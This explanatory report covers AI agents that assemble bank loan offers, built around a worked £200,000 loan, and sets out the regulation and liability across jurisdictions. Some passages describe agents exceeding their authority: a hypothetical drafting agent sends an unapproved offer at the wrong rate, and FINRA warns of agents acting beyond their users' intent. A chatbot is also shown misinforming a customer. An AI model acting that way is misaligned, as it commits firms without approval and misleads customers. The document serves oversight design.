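# AI agents that assemble financial offers and transactions: policy checks, human approval, audit trails and failure modes

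## How agents put together a financial offer

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans steps, uses tools and acts towards a goal someone has given it. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that have separate roles and pass work to one another. Banks, insurers and other financial firms have started to use these systems to prepare offers. An offer is the terms a firm proposes to a customer, including the product, amount, price and conditions. One agent might research a company that wants to borrow, another might price the loan, and others might check it against the firm's policy and draft the letter that a banker signs. The policy is the firm's written rules on what it may offer, to whom, at what price and on whose authority, including the law those rules implement.

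Lenders were already scoring applicants with statistical models and applying their rules in ordinary software before language models. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, reports that earlier automation often handled a single workflow, such as customer onboarding or fraud detection, and that newer systems can connect those workflows. An agent can read accounts that don't fit a standard form, decide which tool to call next and pass the result to another department's system. Some firms told Mills that they already run multi-agent systems across internal processes.

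### One loan

A small firm asks a bank for £200,000 for five years. It will pay interest each year and repay the whole £200,000 at the end. The bank puts the probability of default at 2% a year and expects to lose 45% of the debt if a default happens. Expected loss is the probability of default times the share lost on default times the amount owed:

0.02 × 0.45 × £200,000 = £1,800 a year, or 0.9% of the loan

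Because the debt stays at £200,000 until the last day, the 0.9% applies to the same sum every year, whereas on an instalment loan the sum at risk would shrink. The yearly probability of default also accumulates, so the chance of a default at some point in the five years is a little under 10%.

The interest rate is a sum of five parts:

funding 4.5% + expected loss 0.9% + running costs 1.0% + capital 1.1% + margin 0.5% = 8.0%

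Funding is what the bank pays for the money it lends, and running costs cover staff, systems and premises. The bank also has to keep some of its shareholders' money behind each loan to absorb losses worse than expected, and the 1.1% capital charge pays for tying that money up. The margin is what remains, which on this loan is £1,000 of the £16,000 the customer pays in interest each year.

Under the bank's policy, any loan above £150,000 needs collateral worth at least 50% of the whole loan. Collateral means assets the bank can take if the borrower does not pay. This £200,000 loan needs £100,000 of collateral, but the firm has only £95,000, or 47.5%, so the loan fails the policy check by £5,000. The bank could lend £190,000 instead, for which £95,000 is exactly enough, or ask for another £5,000 of collateral. Someone with the authority could also approve a policy exception, a defined departure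 from policy that requires a documented reason. A system needs a definite way to handle even a gap this small, though an experienced banker might overlook it.

### From application to payment

The chain starts with a research agent, which receives the application and permission to fetch records. It reads the firm's accounts and bank statements, checks the company register and credit bureau, and finds the valuation of the collateral. A language model suits this work because the documents come in many formats. The agent should pass on a structured file containing turnover, existing debts, cash flow and the £95,000 valuation, each with its source and date. Mills warns that a model's output can be plausible without being correct, and every later step will use a wrong figure from this stage as if it were correct.

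The borrower also has an interest in how the application looks to the lender. *MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey et al., 2025), a research prototype for credit assessment, treats the application as a signalling game, a game-theory model in which one side knows more than the other and chooses what to show. The borrower's credit history, income and loan details are signals, and the lender updates its beliefs as they arrive. Developers building the research step therefore have a reason to mark which figures the applicant merely stated and which ones an outside record confirms.

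Risk estimation uses the structured file, not the documents. A statistical model fitted to the outcomes of past loans turns the file's figures into the 2% and the 45%. An agent may call the model and describe its result, but the numbers should come from the model itself, because the bank can test it against past defaults. Financial firms already validate, monitor and document the quantitative models they rely on, a practice called model risk management.

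The pricing step receives those two estimates, along with the funding rate, running costs and capital charge from the bank's own finance systems. The calculation only involves multiplying and adding, so ordinary software can do it, and an agent's part is to fetch the right inputs. The pricing step passes on the 8.0% with its five parts still visible, which they need to be because the total alone wouldn't reveal a wrong estimate. If the default probability were really 3%, expected loss would be 1.35% and would take up nearly all of the margin, but the letter would still quote 8.0%.

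Next the proposed terms go to the policy and legal checks, along with the file. The natural tool for these is a rule engine, which is ordinary software that applies fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input. It compares £95,000 with £100,000 and returns a fail, with the rule that produced it. A language model is a poor choice for this comparison. Mills notes that such models may give different answers to similar questions, which is hard to justify where a firm must treat customers consistently and may have to show why it treated one differently from another. But some rules require interpreting language, such as deciding whether the stated purpose of a loan falls within a prohibited business. An agent can propose an answer and quote the passage it relied on. The checks end in a pass, a fail or a referral, which means sending the case to a person because the system is not allowed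 to decide it or cannot. Many lenders would run the cheapest checks first, before anyone works on pricing, and then run the full set again on the finished terms.

A drafting agent receives the terms and the results of the checks. It writes an offer letter for the customer and a memorandum for whoever will approve the loan. In this case, the memorandum must show the £5,000 shortfall prominently. Language models are better at writing prose than at handling amounts, so a careful design has software insert the £200,000 and the 8.0% into fixed fields, and the model writes only the words around them.

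Approval turns a proposal into a commitment. The approver receives the memorandum, the draft letter and the check results, then approves the offer, refuses it or changes its terms. For simple loans that meet every rule, some lenders let software decide without a person reviewing the case, which is called a straight-through decision. This loan needs human review because of its collateral shortfall.

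Execution follows once the customer accepts. The system confirms that the accepted terms match the approved ones, registers the bank's claim on the collateral, opens the loan account and pays out the £200,000. The bank's existing account and payment software does this work, and an agent at most gives the instruction. Errors are harder to correct after the payout than in a draft, because getting the money back from a firm that has spent it is slow and may fail.

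A sensible chain therefore mixes components, and the mix matters legally as well as technically, because different rules can apply to a statistical score and a language model. In MASCA, by contrast, language models do nearly everything. One agent validates the data, one builds a profile of the applicant and one calculates ratios such as debt to income. A risk team then assesses credit history, income stability and debt burden, while a separate agent makes the case for lending by looking for profitability and mitigating factors. An optimiser weighs the two sides, and a final agent approves or declines the application. The best configuration classified 60% of 200 test applicants correctly. Jajoo and colleagues describe the system as a copy of how real credit teams divide their work, but it copies only part of that work, since no agent sets a price or checks the loan against the lender's policy.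 The agent that gives final approval also belongs to the same system that prepared the case.

### Who may commit the firm

Banks have long had a rule against that arrangement, called separation of duties, under which whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. Someone who does both can approve their own honest mistake unnoticed, or invent a borrower and pay the money to a friend. The rule works by requiring a second person who sees the case differently and has no stake in its approval. Applying it to software takes care, because two agents that run on the same model and read the same file may well make the same mistake.

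Delegated authority sets the limits within which a person or system may commit the firm without asking anyone else. These limits usually cover more than the amount. Suppose an underwriter, the employee who judges loan applications, may approve loans of up to £250,000 that meet policy but may not grant exceptions. The underwriter cannot approve the £200,000 loan, even though it is under the limit, because the missing £5,000 makes it a policy exception. It has to go to someone with authority over exceptions. A firm can set similar limits for software. For example, an agent may propose any terms, and a rule engine may approve loans below a stated amount that pass every check, but neither may grant an exception.

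These two controls govern a single transaction, within a broader arrangement that financial firms call the three lines of defence. The business takes the risk and is responsible for it day to day. Risk and compliance staff set the limits, validate the models and challenge the business. Internal audit checks the work of both and reports to the board. In the example, the lending team wants the loan, the risk department wrote the collateral rule, and the auditors might review the file a year later to see who approved the exception and why.

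Mills expects AI to run customer operations and product delivery in the business, monitor and interpret policy for risk and compliance, and carry out testing for internal audit. The policy check runs inside the business's own chain, seconds after pricing, but it enforces a rule that belongs to the risk department. If the lending team can edit that rule, or reword the instructions of the agent that applies it, the risk department has lost control of the rule without anyone having decided that it should. It is safer to keep the check in the chain and let only risk and compliance change it.

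### Five levels of autonomy

The same chain of components can run with more or less human involvement. Mills describes this with a five-level scale, drawing on a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Each level is named for the human's role. Only the level 3 lending case below comes from Mills, and the rest are illustrations.

| Level | Human role | What the AI does | A lending case |
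|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand | An analyst asks for a summary of the borrower's accounts and does everything else |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the human | Analyst and agent build the cash-flow forecast together, each correcting the other |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads and recommends, with human guidance | The system recommends decisions on small-business loans, and underwriters guide edge cases |
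| 4 | Approver | Prepares or starts actions | The system prepares the whole £200,000 offer, with the exception request, and a credit officer authorises it |
| 5 | Observer | Acts continuously within set boundaries | The system approves and pays out loans that meet policy, and staff watch defaults and complaints |

The name "consultant" is confusing because it refers to the human, whom the system consults while it leads the work. Mills's lending case at this level is also unclear. The general description says that the AI recommends and the human decides, but if underwriters guide only the edge cases, it is not obvious who decides the ordinary ones. An underwriter who accepts every routine recommendation unread has in practice moved to level 5, whatever the firm's documents call the role. Anyone judging such a system should ask what happens to routine loans.

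The £5,000 shortfall makes the example loan an edge case at every level. At level 5, the loan would fall outside the boundaries, and the system would have to refer it. A bank can therefore be at level 5 for plain loans and level 4 for exceptions. Mills does not predict that every use will move up the scale.

Autonomy also differs from automation, as Mills illustrates with lending. Many lenders already assess some loan applications automatically. Adding AI may change the quality of those decisions, but it doesn't change the human role, because no person was deciding those cases before. A twenty-year-old scorecard that approves a loan in a second is fully automated, but it isn't autonomous because it can't vary how it does the task.

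### How far firms have gone

The best available count of firms using AI agents comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank and the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

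The same 80% used agents for decision support, 46% used agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% used agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement. These figures overlap because a firm could report more than one type. They are also based on only 105 firms, so 2% is two firms.

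No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive actions such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned uses. In the loan example, this means agents are starting to do the research and drafting, but very few firms expect them to take over approval or payment soon. Large trading firms seem similarly cautious. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times report, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades.

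Controls lag behind written commitments. According to DIGIT, 94% of full-survey firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such third-party systems, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. Even a bank that knows its collateral rule perfectly may know very little about the model that reads the valuation report.

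All of this is self-reported, and the regulators present it as evidence about the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Mills complains that firms apply "agentic" loosely, even to older rules-based workflows with little autonomy, and would reserve the word for systems that choose their own approach to a task, pick their own tools and judge when to consult a person. This loose usage affects the survey's 46% figure most, because "executing actions within predefined rules" could describe a capable agent under tight limits or a payments workflow from 2015 with a language model added to write the emails. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026), published in the trade publication Risk.net, advises treating claims of AI adoption sceptically because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on investment.

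Other accounts suggest wider deployment. *Agents of Change* (2026), by the trade association techUK, documents live deployments in fraud and financial crime, customer operations, capital markets, insurance and payments, but does not list lending separately. CIO Dive reports that the American bank BNY is deploying hundreds of "digital employees", while TD Bank's US arm is still assessing what agents could do for it. Outsiders can learn little from BNY's figure, because these digital employees could all be level 1 assistants. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports the FCA's view that firms are moving from experiment to deployment.

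The sharpest contrast with the UK figures comes from outside finance. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* covers a poll of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics, in which 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents. Regulation probably explains some of the gap between 41% and the UK ceiling of 9%, and differences in the questions probably explain a good deal of it. "Make or approve material business decisions" is far broader than initiating a payment, and a senior leader answering for a whole organisation may not know what each of its agents is authorised to do. The UK figures are the better guide for a lender because they come from financial firms that were asked about particular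 actions.

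## Establishing which rules apply and who is answerable

No single law governs a system that prepares financial offers. The rules depend on the product, the customer, the country and the software component that performs each step. A firm that settles these four facts before it builds can often choose a design that fits rules it already knows how to follow. If it waits until launch, it may discover only then that, for example, its tool for scoring sole traders in Ireland counts as a high-risk system under EU law.

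### Classifying the system

Loans, life insurance and share trades fall under different rules, often with different regulators, and the rules can differ even between similar products. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals as high-risk, but not the pricing of motor insurance.

UK consumer credit law protects individuals, including sole traders and small partnerships, and excludes business loans above £25,000. The loan in the example falls outside it on both counts, because the borrower is a company and the amount is £200,000. If the bank then uses the same system, unchanged, to offer £10,000 to a sole trader, consumer credit law applies.

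Country means the customer's country as well as the bank's. The AI Act can apply to a bank in London or New York if people in the EU receive its system's output. Component is the least familiar of the four. Regulators have long had expectations for statistical models, but they are still deciding what to expect of agents.

The firm should record, in a page or two, which rules apply to each component, what evidence it will keep and the name of the person answerable for it. It also needs to review this document when the system changes. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an application that starts by presenting financial information and later gains functions that require a licence. Similarly, an agent that drafts letters for a banker to send carries little legal risk of its own, but the risk changes once someone gives it access to outgoing mail.

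### United States: the model is covered and the agents are not

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the guidance on model risk management that American banks had followed since 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new text as Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind it, and generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving".

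Suppose an American bank were making the example loan. Its system would divide like this:

| Component | What it produces | Within the guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent | The borrower's file, with the £95,000 valuation | No, agentic AI |
| Default model | The 2% and the 45% | Yes, statistical estimates |
| Pricing step | The 8.0% rate | No, simple arithmetic |
| Rule engine | A fail, by £5,000 | No, deterministic rules |
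| Drafting agent | The letter and the memorandum | No, generative AI |

The default model is the only component the guidance covers, but it calculates the 2% from turnover and debts supplied by the research agent, which the guidance does not cover. A validator could test the model on clean historical data, find no fault, and miss that the agent misreads one set of accounts in fifty. A bank that took the guidance seriously would test the model on files the agent had prepared.

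The boundary also gives the bank an incentive to replace its statistical model with a language model. The language model's estimate of the probability of default would fall outside the guidance, even though it would serve the same purpose and be harder to test. The agencies say they excluded the technology because it is new and changing fast, which does not imply that they consider it safe.

The rule engine is a less clear case than it appears in the table. Comparing £95,000 with £100,000 involves no theory, but the 50% collateral requirement may come from a statistical study of what the bank recovered on past defaults. The exclusion covers only rules with no such theory behind "their design or use", so a cautious bank would treat the comparison as ordinary software and the study as part of a model.

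Even for the default model, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) version, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), it generally does not apply to smaller banks unless they have significant exposure to model risk. The OCC tells banks that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism, while the FDIC writes that non-compliance "alone" will not. The word "alone" seems to leave room for criticism when a neglected model contributes to some other failing.

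Other laws still apply to the whole chain. A bank must operate safely and soundly, with internal controls and credit underwriting suited to its size. A supervisor can therefore object to weak controls around an agent without classifying the agent as a model. The bank must also obey laws against deceptive practices, money laundering and lending discrimination, and give reasons for refusing credit, whatever software it uses. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that American and European bank regulators were scrutinising AI agents and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption.

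To fill some of the gap, the agencies promised to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC (2026) said in its news release that the request would follow "in the near future". It had not appeared by 9 July, when *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA), still described it as planned. A request for information only gathers views, so binding expectations for agents would be some way off even if it were published now.

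Brokers have had more specific advice than banks. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers, covered AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. FINRA warns that agents may act without a human checking them, exceed the authority their user intended, and take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. It also warns that a general-purpose agent may lack the specialist knowledge a task needs, and that a badly chosen objective could lead an agent to decisions that harm investors. It suggests firms consider which systems an agent can reach, where a person must be involved, how to track what the agent does and how to restrict it. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rule that a firm must supervise its business applies whether an employee or an agent does the work.

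### United Kingdom: old rules and named people

The UK has no financial rules written specifically for AI. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* records that in late 2025 the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that its approach remained technology-neutral and focused on outcomes. Even so, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that have produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools.

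The central rule for retail customers is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) advises firms that use AI to influence prices or judgements of creditworthiness to test the AI's outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and to document what they find and fix. The Duty does not apply to the £200,000 company loan, but a bank that uses one system for companies and sole traders will probably build all of it to the Duty's standard, because keeping two versions consistent is expensive.

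The Senior Managers Regime does apply to the example loan, because it covers how a bank's leaders run its business, including lending that consumer law does not regulate. Regulators approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

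In the example loan, the research agent might misread the £95,000 valuation as £105,000. The rule engine then passes the loan, the bank pays out, and the borrower defaults. The head of lending runs the process in which the mistake occurred, the chief risk officer owns the collateral rule, and the chief operating officer bought the agent from a supplier. Each can plausibly blame one of the others. A firm can prevent that dispute by deciding before launch who answers for the agent's reading errors and writing this into that person's responsibilities. Some firms also assign each agent its own identifier, as the law firm Freshfields notes, so that they can trace an action to one agent and then to its owner.

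According to Albu, the FCA holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for a system whether they build it or buy it. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. This standard is demanding for the four in five firms in the Bank of England's survey that relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

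In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, also set out model risk principles for larger banks to follow. Unlike the American guidance, these ask banks to consider applying relevant parts of their model controls to deterministic rules that materially affect business decisions. In the rule engine, a collateral test that decides whether a loan goes ahead seems to qualify. The principles contain no blanket exclusion for generative AI, but A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reports Mills's view that validating a general-purpose model once is not enough, because its behaviour can drift.

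The FCA added two web pages to this framework in the autumn of 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), dated 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its contact with firms and its testing programmes. The FCA wrote it in response to the Treasury Committee's request for practical guidance by the end of the year. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the main subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The press concentrated on the poor practice. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, carried a summary that mentions weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlighted firms'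 dependence on suppliers.

Examples of this kind are not rules, but a supervisor may well ask why a firm did something the FCA had described as poor practice. Lawyers quoted in Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect such questions in supervision and enforcement, after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms. LawFuel recommends checking each use of AI against the published examples and keeping evidence of the comparison. A firm should also record the date of the version it used, since the FCA changed the page on 1 December, six weeks after publishing it.

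The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. Much of it concerns technology companies, which may need authorisation if their agents arrange credit, give financial advice or make payments. Albu reports that a company is not exempted by calling itself a technology provider. A start-up whose agent matches consumers with lenders may therefore legally be a credit broker, and a bank that buys leads from it should check whether it is.

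The page also says banks should prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank should be able to recognise an agent, find out what the customer has permitted it to do, and decide whether to accept its payment instructions, given the liabilities that could follow. Business Quarter describes the FCA's separate advice to consumers, which is that they can approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits set in advance. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that by the end of the month the FCA was telling firms that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

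### European Union: high-risk uses from December 2027

The EU has a law specifically for AI, the AI Act, which sorts systems by use and lists two financial uses as high-risk. One is evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, as opposed to companies, or giving them a credit score, with an exception for detecting fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. High-risk uses are legal, but they come with duties on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, accuracy and human oversight. A firm must also assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before using it for either purpose.

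A French bank that made the example loan would be outside the credit category because the borrower is a company. But the bank could enter that category without noticing, because lenders to small companies often ask a director to guarantee the debt personally. If the system scores that director's finances, it is evaluating a natural person. Sole traders are also natural persons, whatever the loan is for.

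The rules here also depend on the component, but they distinguish between components differently from the American rules. The Act covers both a statistical credit score and a language model that does the same job. A system that only performs a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting documents for a credit officer, can be exempt from the high-risk label if the firm documents its reasoning. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, and assessing how likely someone is to repay usually involves profiling. A bank that builds its own system also takes on the duties of a provider, which are heavier than those of a firm that only uses someone else's system.

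These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The duties now apply to credit and insurance uses from 2 December 2027. A lender that starts building now should design for them, since its system will probably still be running by then. The AI Act's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system is separate from these high-risk duties, so the delay is no reason to leave it out of a customer-facing agent.

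Latham & Watkins' *10 Key Focus Areas for UK Regulated Financial Services Firms in 2026* reports that the European Banking Authority found no significant inconsistencies between the EU AI Act and the detailed credit and governance rules that European banks already followed, although many had feared a clash. The authority saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Banks' engineers still have to produce the evidence for both sets of rules.

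### Singapore: agents inside the scope

Singapore takes nearly the opposite approach to the United States. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed Guidelines on AI Risk Management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and cover all AI, explicitly including generative AI and agents.

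MAS would have each firm find out where it uses AI, keep an inventory, and rate each use by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Higher-rated uses would need stronger controls. In the example, the research agent would rate high on complexity because its behaviour is hard to predict, and high on reliance because every later step uses its file. A tool that corrects grammar in internal emails would rate low on all three. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for the arrangement, and the controls would cover everything from data and testing to monitoring and changes after launch.

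MAS guidelines are not law, but how well a firm follows them affects how MAS views its risk. MAS proposed a 12-month transition period starting when it issues the final text, so a firm lending in Singapore needs to find out the issue date. Someone building for several countries could reasonably adopt the inventory and the three ratings everywhere. They also cover the gap in the US, because they apply whether or not a component counts as a model.

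### When an unauthorised offer binds the firm

A bank may have to answer to the customer for a mistake, as well as to regulators. Suppose the drafting agent emails the borrower a letter offering £200,000 at 7.0% before anyone has approved the loan, and the borrower signs and returns it. The bank's policy prohibited the loan, nobody had authority to grant the collateral exception, and the rate should have been 8.0%. If the loan went ahead on those terms, the bank would receive £2,000 less interest each year. Its expected margin was £1,000 a year, so it would instead lose £1,000 a year, or £5,000 over the five years.

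Delegated authority is an internal arrangement that the borrower cannot see. Courts in common-law countries, including England, the United States, Canada and Singapore, ask how a reasonable person would have understood the letter. A complete and unconditional letter was probably an offer that the borrower could accept by signing, while one headed "indicative terms, subject to credit approval" probably was not. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a firm is usually bound even when an employee exceeds a limit, if the firm had led the customer to believe the employee could commit it and the customer had no reason to know otherwise.

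Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in the legal sense, and courts have tended to treat its output as the act of the firm that deployed it. The English Court of Appeal did so with a car park's ticket machine in Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking (1971). Most American states have a statute under which automated systems can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms.

A customer cannot knowingly take advantage of a mistake. If the letter had quoted 0.8%, any business borrower would have suspected a misplaced decimal point, and the bank could probably have got out of the deal. At 7.0%, the borrower might think the bank was just being competitive. When two programs deal with each other, it is harder to tell who knew what. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused trades at around 250 times the market price, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held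 the exchange to them. The court considered what the programmer on the other side had known when writing the trading software. That worked because the software followed fixed rules. It is much less clear whose knowledge would count if an agent had worked out its own way of getting the deal.

A firm can also be liable for what its chatbot promises when no contract exists on those terms, as in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but linked to a page on the same site stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. When Moffatt claimed, Air Canada refused, and argued among other things that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called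 that a remarkable submission. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The case is cited for more than it decided. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It found negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information carelessly to someone who reasonably relies on it. It did not hold that a chatbot had made a binding offer. A company borrowing £200,000 would find reliance harder to prove than the grieving passenger did if its letter warned that only a signed loan agreement is binding. Still, the tribunal rejected the argument a bank would be most tempted to try, that the software was a separate party. A bank is better protected if it puts the condition in the letter's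 fixed template, where the agent cannot remove it, and prevents the agent from sending anything itself.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

The argument for leaving the rules alone is that they do not depend on the technology. The Consumer Duty concerns what happens to customers, and the Senior Managers Regime concerns what a named person did, so neither goes out of date when the technology changes. Rules written for a particular technology do go out of date. The EU postponed its high-risk duties before they had ever applied to a lender, and the American agencies defined "model" in a way that left out the systems banks most wanted to ask about. A&O Shearman reports that no firm told Mills the Senior Managers Regime should change. Mills also sees the regime as useful in a technological arms race, because a firm may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but a manager cannot as easily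 dismiss a personal sanction. *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a response from the financial industry lobby group TheCityUK, shows that some members want even clarifications of the rules limited to clearly defined problems supported by evidence.

Critics reply that a rule can apply without giving anyone a usable standard. A senior manager must take reasonable steps, for example, but it is unclear what those are when a system chooses a different route through each case. In TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the law firm's Tamara Raoufi says she thinks it gets harder to determine who is responsible as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. Covington's *UK Financial Services Regulators Approach to Artificial Intelligence in 2026* (2026) describes discussions in which participants doubted whether keeping a human in the loop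 means much once AI makes more of the decisions. The Treasury Committee criticised the regulators before the Mills Review, as Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) notes, and the FCA's October examples have not ended the complaint. David Rundle of the law firm BCLP argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

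More examples could meet much of that criticism without any new law. Shared failure is harder to address because existing duties apply to each firm separately. Forty lenders could each take every reasonable step and still rely on the same language model. If the supplier changed that model and it started to misread valuations, all forty would make the same mistake in the same week, and no senior manager at any of them would be responsible for the combined effect. Mills recognises this risk and recommends that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers over critical suppliers, along with a framework for identifying customers' agents and allocating liability for what they do. But A&O Shearman reports that Mills wants that framework built on existing foundations instead of a new regime.

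For the example loan, the existing rules make the bank answerable, and then its senior managers, and no supplier or agent can take their place. The rules are much vaguer about how much testing and oversight is enough. The argument for new law is stronger for suppliers that many banks share, because today's duties don't extend beyond the individual firm, and for agents that act on a customer's behalf, because those duties were written for dealings with a human.

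## Turning written policy into checks a machine can apply

Once a bank knows which rules apply to a loan, it has to put them into a form that software can test. Lending policies are hard to convert because their writers assume readers already know which parts matter. At Erste Bank in Austria, the policy on lending to companies has 90 numbered paragraphs and seven annexes, and it refers to 38 other documents. Some thresholds are in a table of country-specific figures, and the Austrian bank replaces three of its parent group's paragraphs with its own. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype that turns this policy into rules and checks real loan applications against them. Voboril, a doctoral student at TU Wien, built it during an internship at the bank.

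### From paragraphs to rules

The first step is to list every requirement in the policy, including those in annexes. Many of them can't be checked against the case file. For example, a rule that two people must sign a loan governs the bank's process, and the application doesn't show whether anyone followed it, so the bank has to enforce the rule through its workflow and access rights. Voboril's prototype uses a language model to judge whether each policy paragraph contains a concrete requirement for the content of a loan application. The model then looks for the required information in sample applications and drops the paragraph if it finds none.

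If account managers habitually leave out something a rule requires, the samples will lack it too, and the filter will drop that rule. Someone who knows the policy should read the discarded paragraphs as well as the ones the filter keeps.

Each surviving rule needs the same set of fields. The collateral rule from the example loan might look like this, with an invented paragraph number:

| Field | Content |
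|---|---|
| Condition | The loan is above £150,000 |
| Requirement | Collateral value divided by the whole loan |
| Threshold | At least 50% |
| Exception | Allowed with a documented reason and approval by someone with authority over exceptions |
| If a figure is missing | Refer to a person |
| Source | Lending policy, paragraph 31, version 12 |

Whether a loan passes can depend on the rule's exact wording and how a programmer interprets it. The bank's alternative offer of £190,000 has collateral of exactly 50%, so it passes if the rule requires "at least" 50% and fails if it requires "more than" 50%. If a programmer took the rule to mean half of the amount above £150,000, the full £200,000 loan would pass because the borrower would need only £25,000 of collateral.

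Experienced people encode the same text differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three coders independently turned provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into formal rules. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. Such disagreement can be useful. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), which deals with medical devices, reports that encoding the same requirement several times exposes hidden ambiguity. A bank could encode each paragraph of its lending policy several times, run the same loans through every version, and ask the policy's owner about any paragraph whose versions give different results.

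A lending expert, who may not read code, then has to approve the set of rules. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a tool that converts policy documents into formal logic, and demonstrates it on a mortgage approval policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes a later addition that lets reviewers compare each rule with the original document. That should catch a wrong figure, but it is less useful for seeing how the rules work together.

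Asking a language model to explain the encoded rules is an unreliable way to check them. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested models on policies that control access to cloud systems. The models gave fluent explanations, but even the reasoning models predicted only 59% to 68% of individual allow-or-deny decisions correctly. Newer models may do better, but a lending expert can judge worked cases directly. For example, £95,000 of collateral should pass against a loan of £190,000 and fail against one of £190,001. After approval, the set gets a version number, and any later edit needs a new approval and a new number.

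### What the Erste Bank study found

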